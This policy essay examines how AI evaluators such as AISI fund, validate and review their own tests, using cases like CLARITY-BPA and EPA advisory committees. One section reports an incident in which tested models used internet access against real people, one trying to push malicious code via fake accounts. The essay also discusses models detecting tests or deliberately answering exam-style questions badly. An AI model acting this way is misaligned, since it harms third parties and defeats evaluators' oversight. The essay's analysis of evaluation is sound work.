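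Researchers have studied industry funding much more thoroughly. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* describes a comparison of studies on whether sugary drinks contribute to obesity and diabetes, in which most of the industry-sponsored studies found no effect while nearly all the independent ones found a link. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* notes that this pattern is well established across many fields. Bero and Grundy thought that how sponsors frame the question might partly explain it.

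The evidence on industry's choice of topics is less settled. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an analysis of projects sponsored by food companies, in which 40% examined lack of exercise as a health risk and 10% examined highly processed food. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero described a review of such studies that found sponsors' agendas rarely matched public health needs. However, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree about whether working with industry has skewed what universities investigate.

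There is strong evidence that company money affects research results, and mixed but substantial evidence that it affects topics. There is little evidence that government money does either, partly because few people have looked. The industry effect may not carry over to government funding at full strength, because a drinks company always wants the same answer about sugar, whereas what a state evaluator wants can change with the minister. The food example is still relevant because it shows how the choice of topics can mislead. The research on exercise may all have been sound, and exercise does matter, but a reader of those projects would still come away with a poor idea of what makes people ill.

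### Two tests with the same blind spot

Agencies often guard against a faulty test by using a second one. This helps less if both tests give wrong results for the same models.

Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1−p)

where p is the miss rate of each test and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The first term is the result for independent tests. The second adds the misses that coincide because the tests tend to fail together.

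| Correlation (r) | Dangerous models that both tests miss | Chance that the second test misses a model the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two tests together miss three times as many dangerous models as independent tests would. At a correlation of 1, the second test catches no dangerous models that the first missed, so the money spent on it is wasted.

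Funding one school of methods raises r because its members share assumptions. They learn from the same papers, write similar questions and put them to the model in similar ways. Suppose 10 of every 100 dangerous models can recognise exam-style questions and deliberately answer them badly. Every written test will miss those 10. If each test also misses 10 of the remaining 90, independently of the other tests, it misses 20 in all, as before, but two tests together miss about 11, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. A third written test would lower that number only to about 10, and adding more could not lower it below 10.

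An agency could instead pair the first test with a laboratory trial that misses 40 dangerous models in 100, twice as many as the second written test, but whose errors are independent of the first test's. Together they would miss only 8 in 100. The trial is the better purchase even though it is less accurate, but an agency that judged each proposal separately would probably reject it.

Concentrating on one method can still be justified. A team that spends years improving written tests might halve their miss rate to 10%. If two such tests had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss the same 5.5% of dangerous models. Two independent tests that each miss 20% would do slightly better, with both missing 4%, but perfect independence is unlikely, and a correlation of only 0.1 would raise that figure to about 5.5% as well. It is therefore worth giving up a lot of accuracy for diversity, but not an unlimited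 amount.

The same formula applies to false alarms, the concern in the running example. If a second written test also rates the new model as dangerous, ministers may take that as confirmation even if both tests wrongly count textbook knowledge as practical help. Nobody knows r for real tests of biological risk, because measuring it would require many models whose danger was already clear. An agency can still ask whether two tests would fail for the same reason.

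### Letting outsiders set the priorities

The US Congress once limited a regulator's control over its research priorities. In July 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine airborne particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across). Industry groups disputed the science. In the budget for 1998, Congress gave the agency more money for particle research than it had requested, but told it to have the National Academies identify the most important questions and then monitor progress.

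The Academies' committee published its first report in March 1998 and three more by 2004. It named ten research topics and set out a timetable running to 2010. The committee thought the EPA was focusing too much on measuring whether places met the new limit, and too little on how much particulate matter people breathed in and which kinds harmed them. The Louisiana residents had run into the same sort of agenda control. The EPA was collecting the data it needed to enforce its rule, but those data were poorly suited to finding out whether the rule targeted the right thing.

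The EPA largely followed the advice. It put more effort into studying personal exposure and the toxicity of particles, and in 1999 it began funding five university research centres. By 2004 scientists had a much better idea of how outdoor readings related to the air that individuals breathed. They still could not answer one of the committee's main questions, which was which components of the mixture did the most damage, and the committee's last report called for a systematic programme to find out. The committee had changed what the EPA studied, though it is impossible to know how much the EPA would have changed on its own.

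Two features probably helped. The committee answered to Congress, which controlled the money, and the EPA knew that it would be back to check.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a weaker version in its Science Board, a panel of outside experts whom the agency chooses to advise its head. In 2007 a subcommittee of the board warned that the agency's scientific capacity had fallen so far behind that it could not do its job properly, and Congress provided extra money the following year. The board was willing to criticise the FDA, but its main criticism, that the agency needed a larger budget, was one that any agency might welcome. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether a panel appointed by an agency would tell it to stop funding a favourite method.

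### Who sets the agenda for AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own research priorities. Its list for the Alignment Project, *Our priority research areas*, covers ways to prevent AI systems from acting against the interests of their users or the public, and groups the questions by academic discipline. AISI explains that some topics have more detail mainly because it and its collaborators have worked on them, and that applicants should not take this as a sign of importance. It also invites proposals on topics that are not listed. These are good practices, although applicants seeking funding may still write about whatever AISI describes at greatest length. For other ideas, AISI directs applicants to lists by Redwood Research, a non-profit, and by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make models that AISI tests.

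Ministers can change the agenda more abruptly. When AISI changed its name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

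An elected government is entitled to make such a choice, and there was a reasonable case for it, since models were becoming more capable in areas that affect national security. Kyle did not ban research on bias, and said that other programmes in the department were dealing with it. But Kyle announced the change at a security conference and wrote to the committee ten days later, and no outside body had to consider what would go unstudied. The assurance about other programmes also depended on a department that the government has since decided to break up. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military uses of AI, but warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could lead to unsafe systems being declared safe.

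In the United States, the White House wants political control to extend to individual grants. In May 2026 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 grant-making agencies proposed new rules for federal awards. *Trump targets science in OMB's grants revamp* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that one or more senior political appointees would have to review every discretionary grant before it was issued and check that it would "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Peer review would be advisory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), appointees would have to use their own judgement and not defer to the reviewers. An agency could also cancel a grant already under way if it no longer fitted the agency's priorities. According to Eos, agencies could choose not to advertise a competition publicly if doing so would endanger national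 security or if secrecy served the national interest. This exemption might well cover tests of AI models for weapons risks.

OMB told Bogardus that the aim was transparency, efficiency and responsible use of public money. There is also a democratic argument for the proposal, because voters can remove a president but not a peer reviewer. That argument supports political control over broad priorities better than control over single projects. An appointee may have a mandate to decide that the country needs more research on biological weapons, but rarely has the knowledge to choose between a written test and a laboratory trial. An appointee with the power to cancel projects could also end the trial if its early findings were inconvenient.

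Kovac reported in *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold* that the proposal drew about half a million comments and criticism from both parties. A spending law signed on 2 September 2026 bars OMB from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, up to and including 11 December. In early December the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the biologists' association AIBS, says public pressure persuaded the National Science Foundation to drop the provisions in its draft guidance that rested only on the proposal, but reports that other agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. The news site NOTUS has also reported that agencies are adding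 layers of political review.

The rule would matter to CAISSI mainly if Congress gave it grants to award. It would affect AI evaluation sooner through academics who design tests with grants from other agencies. Frickel and colleagues observed that neglected research sometimes gets done because there are many funders with different views. If every agency had to follow the same presidential priorities, researchers would have fewer places to take an idea that one agency had rejected, and the tests that did get funded would be more likely to miss the same problems.

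### Whether an outside body could keep up

The committee on airborne particles produced four reports in about six years. At the rate Lionel Tarassenko gives for AI, three generations of models a year, perhaps eighteen generations would appear in that time. If a committee tried to specify which capabilities to test in which models, its specifications would be out of date before it finished them.

Questions about methods stay relevant for longer. Whether written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory has been worth asking for several generations of models. An outside panel could review an evaluator's whole portfolio once a year, look for methods likely to fail together, and reserve part of the budget for approaches the agency's staff had neglected. The staff would keep another part for urgent work and explain afterwards how they spent it. The Academies' committee produced its first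 report within months of the budget that called for it, so an annual review seems feasible.

Such a panel would also draw less on the small pool of AI experts. Judging the balance of a research portfolio requires statisticians, laboratory biologists and people who have run trials in other fields, many of whom have never sought money from an AI institute. Some members would need security clearance to see the secret tests.

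Getting the agency to take the panel's advice seriously is harder. If AISI chose the panel and could ignore its advice, the panel would resemble the FDA's Science Board more than the particle committee. Parliament could instead have a select committee commission the review and require AISI to publish a reply, though select committees do not control budgets as Congress does. Even under that arrangement, the hypothetical institute would have had to explain, years before the laboratory trial contradicted it, why it had funded only a written test.

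## An agency judging methods it paid for

When the university team delivers its written test, the hypothetical institute has to decide whether the test is good enough to use. This creates what the international code of ethics for accountants calls a "self-review threat", the danger that accountants will fail to evaluate their own earlier work properly when they rely on it for a new judgement. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from keeping the books of a listed company that it audits. A firm that did both would be unlikely to catch its own bookkeeping mistakes in the audit.

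A state evaluator has the most to defend when it reviews a test it designed and ran itself. It has less to defend when it paid a university for the method, and less still when it only praised someone else's method, although praise is hard to retract once a minister has repeated it in Parliament.

The agency has to judge whether the test has been validated, meaning shown to measure what its users think it measures, reliably enough for the decision it informs. The required reliability depends on the decision, because false alarms that are tolerable in a test used to pick models for closer study would be unacceptable in one used to block a sale. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much and can predict how it will do on similar tasks from the same set. But they do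 not know how far the ability carries over to a different setting, such as a laboratory where a beginner is working, and validation has to establish this.

### How a funded method becomes the official test

The university team writes several hundred questions, has specialists answer them for a human score, and publishes a paper. The institute's staff have met the team regularly and know the test well, so they can have it running within days, and they try it on the next model. Ministers need a way to interpret the score, so the staff treat anything above the specialists' average as a serious warning. When another model arrives, ministers ask how it compares with the last one. Companies start quoting the score in their own safety documents, and an institute abroad borrows the test to avoid writing its own.

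Nobody has had to show that a high score means a novice would get further in a laboratory. The team's paper showed that the questions were difficult and that specialists agreed on the answers. The foreign institute then adopted the test because the first institute used it, and the first institute can now cite that adoption in place of evidence of this link.

Withdrawing the test also becomes harder with every report. After reporting on one model, the institute would owe ministers a correction, but after five it would have to revisit its advice on all of them, and companies that had added costly safeguards because of the scores would want an explanation. It might also have no replacement ready, because it had spent its money on the one method. Validation is least disruptive before the first report to ministers, but that is also when the institute is in the greatest hurry.

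### The CLARITY-BPA programme

The FDA's handling of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in polycarbonate plastic and food can linings, is an unusually well-documented case of self-review. BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By 2010, studies that followed official testing protocols had mostly found it safe at the levels people consume, while many university studies had reported harm to animals at much lower doses. The FDA gave the university studies little weight. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* lists eight such studies that the agency reviewed between 2009 and 2013. All eight reported harm, and the FDA set aside seven, for reasons such as unclear methods or too few doses.

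CLARITY-BPA was meant to end the argument by having both sides study the same animals. The FDA planned it with two other federal bodies, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), and work began in 2012. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* describes it as a cooperative agreement between agency staff and university researchers.

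The FDA's toxicology centre ran the main experiment, known as the core study. It was a guideline study, meaning it followed standard protocols and record-keeping rules that regulators accept. NIEHS paid 14 university teams to examine animals and tissues from the same experiment for effects that guideline studies rarely measure, such as changes in behaviour. The university scientists helped settle the protocol, according to *Consortium-Based Science*. The National Toxicology Program held the codes identifying each animal's dose so that no researcher would know it while taking measurements.

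*Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) describes the study design. Staff dosed pregnant rats by gavage (through a tube into the stomach) from the sixth day of gestation, then dosed the pups directly from the day after birth. Some pups were dosed for three weeks and others for life. The researchers examined animals from both groups after one year and after two.

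Some rats received BPA daily at one of five doses, which rose in tenfold steps from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Others received one of two doses of ethinyl oestradiol, the synthetic hormone in many contraceptive pills. If those rats had not responded, the experiment could hardly have detected a chemical that imitates oestrogen more weakly. A control group received only the liquid that carried the chemicals.

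The FDA's scientists concluded that BPA caused no adverse effects below the highest dose. They thought that dose, 25,000 micrograms, might have caused some changes in the females' reproductive organs and the males' pituitary glands. They also found statistically significant differences at lower doses, including in mammary tumours among females on the lowest dose. But they attributed little importance to these differences because they did not increase with the dose, sometimes appeared in only one group, and formed no consistent pattern across organs, ages or the two arms of the study.

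The statistics partly support this view. A test at the usual 5% level will flag a harmless substance in about one in 20 comparisons. In 100 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The core study made very many comparisons, so some of the low-dose differences were almost certainly due to chance, though this calculation cannot show that all of them were.

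The National Toxicology Program released a draft of the results in February 2018. The FDA announced in *Statement from Stephen Ostroff, M.D., Deputy Commissioner for Foods and Veterinary Medicine* that its initial review supported its view that authorised uses of BPA were safe. It welcomed the outside peer review planned for April, but it had announced its conclusion two months before the reviewers met. Three of the university investigators, vom Saal, Flaws and Soto, objected at once in *FDA statement on BPA's safety is premature*.

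The reviewers largely supported the core study's conclusions. But Flaws and Warner (2019) pointed out in *Response to the Comments of Delclos et al* that the National Toxicology Program had excluded anyone who had published on BPA from reviewing it. There are more than 30,000 publications on the chemical, so the rule excluded many of the people who knew most about it.

### The university teams' findings and objections

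*The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies over the 20,000-Fold Lowering* (vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the university teams found significant effects at the lowest dose in the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart. Some responses changed direction between 25 and 250 micrograms instead of rising steadily with the dose. Hormones can behave like this because a small amount may stimulate a receptor that a large amount shuts down. If BPA does the same, a rule that dismisses any effect that doesn't grow with the dose will dismiss real effects.

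The two sides had agreed to combine their results in a joint review. vom Saal and colleagues complain that the FDA did not take part, and the National Toxicology Program did not try to integrate the findings in its final report. The university teams published their own synthesis in 2020. Panko, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reported that the teams drew on eight of the studies and estimated a safe human dose thousands of times below the limits regulators were using.

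Critics also disputed the design. *EHN's Exposed*, an investigation by Environmental Health News, reported that the FDA had insisted on the strain of rat and on gavage, and had given some university teams few animals. The FDA (2022) answered several of these criticisms in comments to a California agency that was considering whether BPA causes cancer.

| Objection | The FDA's reply |
|---|---|
| The strain of rat responds poorly to oestrogens | Earlier studies had found effects of BPA in related rats, and these rats responded clearly to ethinyl oestradiol |
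| Gavage is stressful, and the study had no control group without it | Resources were limited, and in an earlier 90-day study controls with and without gavage gave similar results |
| Stray BPA may have contaminated some animals, including controls | This was possible for about 20% of animals, but leaving them all out barely changed the conclusions |
| The study was not sensitive enough to detect cancers | It used looser statistical tests than usual, which made false alarms more likely |

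The reply on contamination is convincing, and the response to ethinyl oestradiol shows that the rats were not wholly insensitive. But vom Saal and colleagues are right that these rats did not show the expected response to low doses of a thyroid hormone, so the experiment may have missed any harm BPA does through the thyroid. They also concede that the university teams failed to reproduce some of their own earlier findings in this strain.

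The FDA told California not to draw conclusions from the rare tumours, because 50 animals of each sex per group is too few to detect rare events. This somewhat weakens the FDA's own position, since a study that small can't rule out a rare harm either.

Both sides had a position before they saw the data. The FDA had reaffirmed in 2014 that BPA was safe in its authorised uses, and it ran the core study itself. Many of the university scientists were trying to reproduce results on which they had built their reputations. Blinding kept both sides from biasing their measurements, but they interpreted the results afterwards, when everyone could see which interpretation favoured which side. They had agreed on the animals and the doses, but evidently not on a rule for deciding whether an effect that appears only at a low dose counts as real.

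Other readers of the core study have not settled the matter. Badding and colleagues, who work for a consultancy and for the plastics manufacturer Covestro, went further than the FDA, arguing that even the changes at the highest dose were not harmful. Like the FDA, *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* concludes that the study found no consistent effects at low doses.

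### Europe's much lower limit

The European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had not run the experiment, to take the results into account when it reassessed BPA. EFSA published its review protocol beforehand and invited comments. In its 2023 opinion, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, it considered both the core study and the university studies. It cut the tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram to 0.2 nanograms, a factor of 20,000. The tolerable daily intake is the amount a person can safely consume every day for life. The lowest dose in CLARITY-BPA was 12,500 times the new limit. The EU banned BPA in most food packaging in December 2024.

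EFSA based its limit on an increase in a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation, which nobody in CLARITY-BPA had measured (*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*). So although EFSA had no stake in the experiment, its limit doesn't show that the university teams were right about CLARITY-BPA. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which had not run the experiment either, objected that a change in those cells is not in itself a disease and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA.

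So agencies can disagree by a factor of 1,000 even when none of them is defending its own experiment. EFSA had an advantage because it publicly committed to a method for weighing the evidence before it reached an answer. Its critics could therefore challenge the review method, or the choice of blood cells, without having to argue about whether EFSA was protecting its own work.

### How regulators separate developing a test from validating it

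Toxicologists have formal procedures for deciding whether to trust a new test. The most widely used is Guidance Document 34, which the OECD issued in 2005. It treats validation as establishing a test's reliability and relevance for a defined purpose. A test is reliable if it gives the same results over time, both within and between laboratories, when they follow the same protocol. It is relevant if what it measures is meaningfully connected to the harm in question.

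A test's developer writes the protocol and transfers it to at least one other laboratory. This transfer usually exposes instructions that only the developer understood. Several laboratories then run the test on reference chemicals whose effects are known, labelled only with code numbers so that nobody can guess the right answer. Independent experts review the results, and regulators decide whether to accept the test.

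| Procedure | Who develops the test | Who checks it | Who accepts it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US committee on alternative test methods (ICCVAM) | A company, university or agency | Several laboratories, then an outside expert panel | Each federal agency for its own purposes | Usually years; agencies have 180 days to answer a recommendation |
| EU reference laboratory for alternatives to animal testing | Usually a company or university | Several laboratories, then the reference laboratory's scientific advisory committee | EU regulators, often through the OECD | Usually years |
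| FDA qualification of drug development tools | A company, university or consortium | FDA staff, sometimes with outside advisers | The FDA | Targets of 3, 6 and 10 months for three rounds of review, plus the time to gather evidence |

ICCVAM has members from more than a dozen federal agencies, so an agency that sponsors a method has to persuade colleagues who did not pay for it. ICCVAM first evaluated a mouse test for skin allergies, which an expert panel reviewed in 1998 and the OECD adopted in 2002. The EU reference laboratory's predecessor began a study of skin irritation tests in 2003, in which laboratories applied 58 coded chemicals to artificial human skin. The advisory committee endorsed a test in 2007, and an OECD guideline followed in 2010. The process took seven years, which is about 20 generations of AI models.

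Under the EU arrangement, the reference laboratory can coordinate a validation study and then ask its own advisory committee to review it. This is a weakness because the separation depends on the committee's outside members being willing to disagree with the laboratory that hosts them.

The FDA's qualification programme covers tools that companies use in drug trials, such as blood markers and patient questionnaires. A developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. The FDA qualifies a tool only for a stated "context of use", such as detecting kidney damage in early trials, and a company that wants to use it for something else must make a new case. Reviews often take longer than their targets, and by 2025 the FDA had qualified fewer than ten biomarkers under the programme. The context of use seems more useful for AI than the procedure around it.

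Regulators vary a good deal in how they treat tools they built themselves. The FDA's medical device centre publishes a catalogue of tools from its own laboratories, but warns manufacturers that it has not qualified these tools or assessed whether they suit any specific context of use. Unlike the hypothetical institute, the agency does not treat having built a tool as a substitute for validating it.

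The EPA let outsiders review its own tool. EPA scientists had combined 18 laboratory tests in a computer model that predicts whether a chemical will act on the oestrogen receptor. They compared its predictions with results for reference chemicals, and in December 2014 they presented it to a standing scientific panel. The EPA appoints the panel's members from names put forward by two other federal bodies. In June 2015 the EPA announced that it would accept the model in place of some existing tests. The EPA still made the decision, and its scientists had spent years gathering data first, but the outside review added only about six months.

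### Inspect and reliability

AISI's best-known contribution to reliable AI testing is Inspect, a software framework that it released in 2024 for anyone to use and modify. Inspect sends a test's questions to the model, lets the model use tools if the test requires them, then records and scores the answers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, and they would like it to become the industry standard. That would lower costs for new testing firms and give AISI a lasting influence on the field.

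Shared software makes it much easier to tell whether a test is reliable. If two institutes run the same questions through Inspect and get different scores, they can compare their settings line by line. Outsiders can also read the code, which they cannot do with a secret set of questions.

A flaw in how Inspect records or scores answers would cause correlated errors at every institute that uses it, and their matching results would look like confirmation. AISI also has a reputational stake in Inspect that grows with each new user. A second institute that wants to validate an AISI test should therefore score a sample of the answers by hand or with other software.

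In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that the American standards agency would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Data that AISI did not choose could be a useful check on its results. But when Cybersecurity Dive covered the American center's voluntary testing agreements, it was unclear what standards the center would apply, so the two countries may not yet have an agreed measure for comparing scores.

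Sharing software cannot establish that a test is relevant. Two institutes can agree that a model answered 80% of the questions and both be wrong about what that score means for a would-be attacker.

### The laboratory trial and relevance

The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices in effect tested the relevance of written benchmark questions. Hong and colleagues suggested two explanations for the gap between the trial's results and the models' high scores on those questions. The first is that experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert can recognise a bad answer or ask a sharper question, while a novice may be unable to do either. The second is that the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. About 40% of those with AI access never uploaded a photograph to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps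 because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Participants with AI succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. A single written score would hide this difference, so even a validated test might need to report separate results for different kinds of task.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, paid for the trial together with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which was consulted on the design and authorised publication. Employees of several AI companies also helped with design and operations. The companies had an obvious interest in a reassuring result, and the trial's headline result was fairly reassuring. The absence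 of funding from a state evaluator therefore does not make the laboratory result the disinterested one.

The researchers limited what any funder could do. They registered the main outcome before participants began, and the funders had no authority over the study's design or implementation. Couriers mixed samples from the two groups before staff assessed them. The team lowered the success threshold for producing virus after the laboratory work ended, but it did not yet know who was in which group, so it could not have chosen a threshold to favor a particular result.

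Blinding also let the trial use experts who had a stake in the question. A committee of three decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in one of the analyses. One member was lead author on a well-known written virology test, and another had written a study showing that models outperform experts on such tests. Both might have preferred the written tests to come out well, but they made their decisions without knowing which participants had used AI. CLARITY-BPA blinded its measurements in a similar way. Hong's team had also fixed its statistical plan before removing the blinding, which left less room to argue afterwards about what counted as a result.

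The trial still could not settle whether written tests are valid. The team had planned for 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, far more than did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate. Measuring how far people get through the steps, as Hong's team also did, would be cheaper, but a novice who completes more steps is not necessarily closer to a finished virus.

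### AISI investigates its own incident

AISI faced a different kind of self-review when one of its own tests went wrong in late July 2026. During an exercise in which models attacked a simulated computer network, some of them used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm and published its findings in August in *AISI's Incident Report* (2026).

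AISI had designed the test, so it had to judge both the models' behaviour and its own. It was more candid in its report than sceptics of self-review might expect. AISI admitted that it had left internet access open without reconsidering the risk as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring built for the test. It also admitted that in a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. This mistake matters for validity, because a model that breaks the rules when it thinks the task is otherwise impossible may behave differently when it thinks a permitted solution exists. AISI added that some models had misbehaved even with correct instructions.

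But AISI also decided what counted as a violation (19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs), how serious each one was and how to describe its own conduct. It called itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices. Its interests were mixed, since a dramatic finding about the models, unlike a finding that the test was badly built, shows why the country needs AISI. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, noted suspicions that the incidents were a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' new tools. An evaluator that reports only on itself can offer little besides its own account in reply to such suspicions.

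AISI planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR is well qualified, though the field is small enough that a senior author on the laboratory trial works there. By 1 October AISI had tightened its controls, with support from another government body, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its testing (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Although the Centre had helped with the repairs, AISI itself announced that they were sufficient.

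Later that month AISI (2026) published a further analysis of why the models had acted as they did, and Anthropic, which made the model responsible for most of the violations, conducted its own. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reported that both organisations found this model the most aggressive of those tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Presumably Anthropic would rather blame the test and AISI the model, so a finding they share is more credible than one from either alone. An outside reviewer should start with the point on which they disagree.

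### Whether a second institute could validate a test in time

Checking reliability need not take long. AISI's six-day turnaround on the original Mythos suggests that running a finished test takes days. A second institute could rerun a new written test within a few weeks, using models already on sale or ones whose weights anyone can download, so it would need no early access or permission from Washington. The international network of AI institutes has already held joint exercises of this sort. In one, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and the participants were more interested in problems with their methods than in the models' scores.

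Establishing relevance takes much longer. Hong's team began its laboratory work in June 2025 and released its paper the following February. That is nearly eight months, or about two generations of models, not counting preparation. A minister who needs advice about a model that goes on sale next week will not wait that long.

An institute should be allowed to use a new test provisionally straight away, but only for a stated context of use, and it should label anything beyond that as unvalidated. A second institute would have a month or so to rerun the test and perhaps a year to arrange a study of its relevance. If nobody had done the study by then, the provisional status would lapse and the first institute could no longer cite the test in advice to ministers. This would be fast enough, because a test method usually outlasts the model it is used on. For the first urgent result, the only benefit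 would be that the institute had to admit how little it knows.

A partner institute that uses the same software and hires from the same few companies may repeat the first institute's mistakes. If two institutes regularly validate each other's tests, each has a reason to be lenient, so a country should change partners from time to time. Money may be a greater obstacle than time. The American center would struggle to pay for a trial with 700 participants out of $10 million a year. If the first institute paid instead, it would again be funding the evidence on its own test. Several governments could share the cost and let a body outside all of them choose the researchers.

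In the running example, a second institute would have examined the written test before it became official. It would have found that the test could identify models that know a great deal about dangerous biology, but that nobody had shown whether this knowledge helps a novice. The test's context of use would then have been selecting models for laboratory trials. When the latest model outscored the specialists, the institute would have told ministers that the model needed a trial and probably some precautions in the meantime, rather than that the danger was already serious.

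The two institutes would also have agreed in advance what would count against the test. Suppose they had decided to stop using it as evidence about novices if a trial ruled out a doubling of the success rate. The real trial by Hong and colleagues would not have met that standard, because its plausible range for a typical task extended to a 2.62-fold increase. If the trial in the example were equally uncertain, the second institute would tell ministers that they did not yet have good reason to trust the written test as a guide to what novices can do, that the trial had not refuted it, and that a larger trial was necessary. The first institute would appear as a witness.

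## Whether scientists funded by an agency can review its work

The hypothetical institute will want outside scientists to help it decide between its written test and the laboratory trial, and several of the best qualified hold its grants. It could refuse to appoint them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted such a rule for its advisers in 2017 but had to drop it less than three years later.

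### The EPA's ban on its own grant-holders

The EPA had 22 advisory committees at the time and could not easily ignore them. For instance, if it proposes an air-quality limit that departs from the recommendations of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, the law requires it to explain why. University scientists with EPA grants had long served on these committees, under safeguards that a federal judge in New York described in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Cote, 2020). Members disclosed their finances, ethics officials checked each new task for conflicts, and members left the discussion when their own research came up.

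Some politicians thought this was too lax. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2012), Republican congressman Joe Barton asked the head of the EPA in 2012 whether it was a conflict of interest to fund people who also sat on the agency's review committees.

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, a later head of the EPA, issued a directive barring anyone who currently held an EPA grant from every EPA advisory committee. The reason given in the explanatory memo was that such grants could create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's objectivity. In *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), the EPA calculated that members of three committees had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving. Those committees had about 70 seats in total, so the average was roughly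 $1 million a seat. That is a lot of money, but a research grant pays for staff, equipment and university overheads as well as the scientist's own time.

Panel members with EPA grants had to give up either the grant or their seat. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was serving on a panel on airborne particles when the EPA made contact in March 2018. Adams chose to keep the grant, so the agency removed Adams from the panel.

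The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the university scientists on two of the largest scientific committees before and after the change. For comparison, GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* gave the equivalent counts for the start of the previous administration.

| Committee | January 2017 | March 2018 | January 2009 | March 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
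| Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 33 of 40 (83%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

These figures do not show how many people the ban removed, because some members' terms had ended anyway. The EPA pointed out that five members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had already served six years and could not continue. The number of government employees on that board rose from three to six, and the number of industry employees rose from one to three. A federal appeals court in Boston found that industry-affiliated membership of the Science Advisory Board had tripled since the directive, EHS Daily Advisor reported.

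Critics objected most to this shift. The directive excluded people with EPA money but left the fairly tolerant rules on company money unchanged. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the appeals judge Tatel quoted an example from the federal ethics regulations. A chemist whose employer is developing an AIDS vaccine may advise on standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect the employer only as one of a class of companies. Under the directive, a chemist with an EPA grant could not advise the EPA on anything. In *Scott Pruitt Deals Yet Another Blow to Independent Science Advice*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused regulated companies of inverting the idea of a conflict of interest. The directive also exempted state, tribal and local governments, although they receive EPA grants.

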